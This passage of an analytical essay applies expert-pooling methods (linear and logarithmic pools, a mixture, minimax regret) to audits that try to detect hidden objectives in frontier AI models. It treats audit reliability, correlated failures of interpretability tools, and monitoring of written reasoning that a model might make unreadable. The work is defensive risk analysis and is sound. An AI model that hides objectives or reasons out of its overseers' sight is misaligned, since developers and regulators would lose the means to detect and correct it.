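A modeller who uses the mixture can still get 3.1% by mistake. If the simulation picks a new expert and a new value of d for each audit, the five audits become independent and the answer is the same as for d = 0.5. If it keeps the same expert for all five audits but draws a new d from that expert's curve each time, the answer is (0.1⁵ + 0.9⁵)/2, or 30%. So nearly all of the effect comes from keeping the same expert.

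The NRC's guidance on uncertainty in nuclear risk assessments calls this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. When a plant has several identical valves, an analyst estimates all their failure rates from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for all of them. Analysts who ignore the correlation underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty about it. They may also drop an accident sequence from the model because its probability looks negligible. The guidance notes that including the correlation is often easier than showing that it doesn't matter.

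Additional audits help much less under the mixture. If d were 0.5, a developer would need to audit seven models with hidden objectives to bring the chance of missing all of them below 1%. The number rises to nine under the logarithmic pool and 113 under the mixture.

This affects how much a clean audit record should reassure a developer. Suppose five models in a row have passed. Ignoring false alarms, the five clean reports divide the odds that all five are hiding an objective by 32 if d is 0.5 and by 21 under the logarithmic pool, but only by about 3 under the mixture. The mixture gives weight to the pessimist's view that audits usually miss hidden objectives, and if that view is right, five clean reports would be unsurprising even if every model were hiding one.

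The mixture gives 31% on the assumption that all five models are equally hard to audit. One objective might be easier to find than another, which would make the misses less closely linked. But the experts disagree about whether audits work on frontier models at all, and whoever is right about that is probably right about most of the five.

### A required level of confidence

A safety policy might set a standard for the audit itself, such as requiring the developer to be 95% confident that d is at least 0.3. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims of this kind, such as 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. They also cite the US aviation regulator's requirement that failures that would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once per billion flight hours. That standard limits a rate but doesn't set a level of confidence that the rate is low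 enough. When a rule does set a level of confidence, whether it is met depends on the whole distribution.

When a and b are whole numbers, the probability that a beta-distributed d is at least 0.3 equals the probability of getting at most a − 1 successes in a + b − 1 trials, each with a 0.3 chance of success. Here there are always 19 trials:

- for the pessimist, at most one success: 0.7¹⁹ + 19 × 0.3 × 0.7¹⁸ = 0.010
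- for the optimist, at most 17 successes: more than 0.999
- for the linear pool, the average of those two: 0.505, or 51%
- for the logarithmic pool, at most nine successes: 0.967, or 97%

The audit falls far short of the standard under the linear pool but passes under the logarithmic pool. Under the logarithmic pool, it would pass even if the optimist had slightly less than half the weight. Under the linear pool, the optimist would need about 95% of the weight for the audit to pass.

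A regulator who read only "97% confident" would not know that one of the two experts is 99% confident of the opposite. The 97% also drops to about 54% if the modeller allows a 1% chance that each expert's distribution is useless, as in the earlier test of the logarithmic pool, while the linear pool's figure hardly changes.

The logarithmic pool can also be the stricter of the two. If the policy required d to be at least 0.6, the linear pool would give 50% confidence that it is, and the logarithmic pool only 19%. Because the logarithmic pool has a single peak at 0.5, it gives high confidence that d exceeds thresholds well below 0.5 and low confidence that it exceeds thresholds well above 0.5. The linear pool's confidence stays close to 50% throughout the wide gap between the experts, which accurately reflects not knowing which of them is right.

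A standard that specifies a confidence level should therefore also specify how to combine the experts, or a developer could pick whichever method passes.

### What it is worth to find out

Suppose a developer can afford either the audit or another safeguard, which everyone agrees would catch a hidden objective with probability 0.45. Since the mean of d is 0.5 under either pool, a developer who had to choose now would choose the audit.

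If the developer could learn d first, it would switch to the other safeguard whenever d turned out to be below 0.45. The value of learning d is the chance of a switch multiplied by the average gain from switching:

- for the mixture, 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.175
- for the logarithmic pool, 0.329 × 0.071 = 0.023

Under the mixture, the pessimist has an even chance of being right that the audit is nearly worthless, so the developer might avoid a large mistake. Under the logarithmic pool, d has a 33% chance of being below 0.45, but it would usually be only slightly below, so the mistake would be small. The gains are on the same scale as d, so a gain of 0.175 means catching 17.5 more of every 100 models with a hidden objective.

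No real study would reveal d exactly, so these figures are upper limits. A single audit of a model with a real, unplanted objective would come close to the mixture's limit. If we treat the two camps' forecasts for it, 0.9 and 0.1, as exact, the audit has an even chance of missing the objective. A miss would cut the optimist's weight to 0.1 and the mean of d to 0.18, so the developer would switch and gain 0.27. A detection would not change the choice, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.27, or 0.135.

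For a model with a planted objective, the forecasts from the earlier example are 0.9 for the optimist and 0.75 for the pessimist. A miss then has a 17.5% probability and would lower the mean of d for frontier models to 0.33, so the expected gain is 0.175 × 0.12, or 0.021. Finding one real case would be worth more than six times as much to this developer as testing one planted case.

A funder who used the logarithmic pool would see little reason to pay for either study, since even perfect knowledge of d would be worth only 0.023. But a funder who thinks one of the camps is roughly right should use the mixture and pay for the study.

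Some research teams already choose their work partly by what they can test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues for proxy tasks that are linked to a concrete safety goal and that researchers can check on today's models. Planted objectives are such a proxy, but a weak one for d on frontier models, because both camps expect audits to find them.

The disagreement about d might not be the best one to study first. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk estimate, and for the most influential disagreement between experts. They expect that, at first, this will often favour quantities such as the size of the harm, because those, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The two camps' miss probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, differ by a factor of nine. If estimates of the harm differed by a factor of a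 thousand, a funder could well learn more by narrowing that range.

These calculations measure the value of what research reveals about d, but research can also raise d. If a new tool would raise d by 0.1 whichever expert is right, it is worth the same under both pools. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda makes a related case for continued investment in interpretability. He thinks it would be worth the investment if it made the first AI systems capable of transforming society safer, even if it never worked on superintelligence. But it is probably not his first choice for those first systems, because he sees easier gains in monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

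### Which safeguard to add

Most developers would want more than one safeguard. Suppose a developer already runs the interpretability audit and can add one more check. It could pay a fresh team to repeat the audit with the same tools, or it could add the unrelated safeguard that catches 45% of hidden objectives. Assume that, for any given value of d, the two audits succeed or fail independently. The chance that both checks miss a hidden objective is then:

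| | Repeat the audit | Add the unrelated safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 41% | 27.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 26% | 27.5% |

The better choice between a second audit and an unrelated safeguard with a 45% chance of success depends on the pooling method. Under the logarithmic pool, the second audit is slightly better because its mean chance of success is 50%. Under the mixture, it is much worse because it will probably fail whenever the first one does. A developer who uses the mixture should prefer any unrelated safeguard with more than a 17% chance of success to a second audit. Under the logarithmic pool, the safeguard would need more than a 48% chance.

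*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about AI safety research in general. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

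They compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways of failing and tentatively found that the techniques share many failures. Most of the techniques are ways of training a model. They left out safety evaluations and monitoring, which they consider promising additions because these methods work so differently, so their results don't show how far the failures of an audit overlap with those of other checks. They do give one reason interpretability tools might fail together, which is that some depend on safety-relevant behaviour having a stable representation inside the model. If it has none, running more tools of that kind won't help.

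A set of safeguards can also be less varied than it looks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called for a portfolio of methods and described himself as a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. Probes take little compute, and he reports that they work. But a portfolio of audits, probes and other monitors of a model's internals might fail together if the pessimist is right about interpretability.

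Reading a model's written reasoning looks more independent, since it doesn't require anyone to interpret activations. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thought it reasonably likely that this method would fail on the models that most need watching, because they may reason in a form that people can't read. Restricting what a model can do depends less on detecting its intentions. Nanda also suggests asking many copies of a model the same question while they cannot coordinate, and looking for inconsistencies.

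An unrelated safeguard also makes deployment less dependent on the optimist. To meet the 2% limit after two clean checks, the chance that both miss must be at most 0.174, assuming that the second check adds no false alarms. With the unrelated safeguard, that requires

0.55 × (0.9 − 0.8w) ≤ 0.174

so the optimist needs about 73% of the weight instead of 91%. With a second interpretability audit, the mixture requires

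0.814 − 0.8w ≤ 0.174

or about 80%. Here 0.814 is the pessimist's chance that both audits miss.

### Leaving the views separate

So far the developer has had to combine the experts' judgements. David Keith argued in his essay on climate assessments, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996), that analysts often should not. The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right, and experts who disagree may understand the world differently. He preferred to carry each judgement through the analysis separately and see whether the disagreement changes the answer.

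*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, reaches a similar view. It treats large differences between experts as potentially useful, because they may reveal separate schools of thought, and suggests analysing how each judgement affects the assessment. For the optimist and the pessimist, a report by camp would look like this:

| Result | Optimist | Pessimist |
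|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Chance of missing all five models | 0.01% | 62% |
| Confidence that d is at least 0.3 | More than 99.9% | 1% |
| Better single safeguard | Audit | The one worth 0.45 |
| Misses removed by adding the 0.45 safeguard to the audit | 45% | 45% |

The last row needs no pooling because both experts agree that adding the unrelated safeguard would remove 45% of the remaining misses, although they disagree about how many there are. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can matter more than agreement on the numbers. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the damage and still rank the possible interventions in the same order. A developer who only wants to know what to improve next could act on that ranking. Setting or enforcing a risk threshold is more demanding and may require cautious assumptions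 and upper-bound estimates.

The NRC guidance includes a method for finding such upper bounds, called bounding analysis, which uses the worst credible outcome. An outcome is credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. If the result is acceptable even in that case, the analyst can skip the detailed calculation. The pessimist's distribution could serve as the bound on d if the pessimist has good reasons for it.

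With a 2% limit, the developer needs to weigh the experts against each other only when p is between about 2.1% and 16%. Below that range, the model meets the limit after a clean audit even on the pessimist's view. Above it, the model fails even on the optimist's view. The lower figure is barely above the limit because the pessimist expects a clean audit to tell them little. A developer who wants to satisfy both camps therefore needs other evidence that makes a hidden objective unlikely before the audit starts.

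Separate results have drawbacks too. A developer can quote the 1.2% and a critic the 9.5%, and neither will have said anything false. The number of results also grows quickly with the number of disputes. Three disputes with two sides each produce eight results, and most readers would average them informally or pick the one they like.

Publishing the break-even weight avoids some of this. The modeller reports both camps' results and adds that deployment meets the 2% limit only if the optimist deserves at least 91% of the weight. Readers don't have to accept the modeller's weights or choose exact weights of their own. A board whose members put the optimist's weight anywhere from 30% to 70% can agree not to deploy. With a limit of 5%, the break-even weight would be 56%, and the same board would be split.

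### Whether a decision implies a weight

Supporters of pooling reply that a developer who refuses to state a weight still has to deploy the model or hold it back, and that either choice implies some weighting of the experts. In the 2% example, deploying makes sense only if the developer gives the optimist at least 91% of the weight, and holding back makes sense only if that weight is 91% or less.

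Minimax regret is one of the best-known decision rules that try to do without weights. For each option and each expert, the developer calculates the regret, which is how much worse the option is than the best one available if that expert is right. The developer then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

To apply the rule to the 2% example, suppose that deploying a model with a hidden objective costs 100 units and holding any model back costs 2. A developer who minimised expected cost would then deploy only if the chance of a hidden objective was below 2%, so these costs match the limit. After the clean audit, the expected costs are:

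| | If the optimist is right | If the pessimist is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 1.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Hold back | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |

Under minimax regret, the developer holds the model back without stating a weight for either expert. But with two options and two experts, the rule always leads to the same decision as weighting the experts equally, because both methods compare the same two numbers, here 7.5 and 0.8.

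*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes a version that keeps the distributions separate but gives each a weight, which multiplies its regret. In the example, a developer using this version would deploy if

w × 0.84 > (1 − w) × 7.52

which requires w to be above 90%. This is the earlier break-even weight in another form. The 91% applies before the audit, and the clean report moves enough weight to the pessimist to turn 91% into 90%.

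With more options, minimax regret can produce a pattern of choices that no fixed set of weights would produce. In the earlier example, the audit catches 0.9 of hidden objectives if the optimist is right and 0.1 if the pessimist is, while the safeguard catches 0.45 either way. The largest regret is 0.35 for the audit and 0.45 for the safeguard, so the rule selects the audit. Suppose a third option catches 0.2 if the optimist is right and 0.6 if the pessimist is. The rule rejects it because its largest regret is 0.7. But it raises the best available result in the pessimist's case from 0.45 to 0.6, which raises the audit's largest regret from 0.35 to 0.5. The rule now selects the safeguard, so an option the developer would never choose has reversed the choice between the other two. Averaging with equal weights gives the audit 0.5, the safeguard 0.45 and the third option 0.4, so the audit comes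 first with or without the third option.

Defenders of such rules can accept this and say that a developer who doesn't know the weights has good reason to guard against large mistakes. The developer's attitude to disagreement might also reasonably depend on who disagrees. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, a 2024 paper on combining expert opinions, describes a decision-maker who prefers to hedge when they fear that the most optimistic expert is overoptimistic, but not when they fear that the most pessimistic expert is too gloomy. That is a fair description of how people behave, but as a policy for audits it would let a developer who is keen to release a model discount the pessimist whenever that was convenient.

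One way to catch this is to compare the weights implied by several decisions. Deploying under the 2% limit after a clean audit implies a weight of at least 91% on the optimist. If the same developer has replaced audits of its other models with the safeguard worth 0.45, for reasons other than cost or convenience, that choice implies that 0.1 + 0.8w is at most 0.45, so the optimist's weight is at most 44%. No single weight fits both decisions. The developer should have to explain the difference, perhaps by giving a reason to think that the tools work better on one model than on the others.
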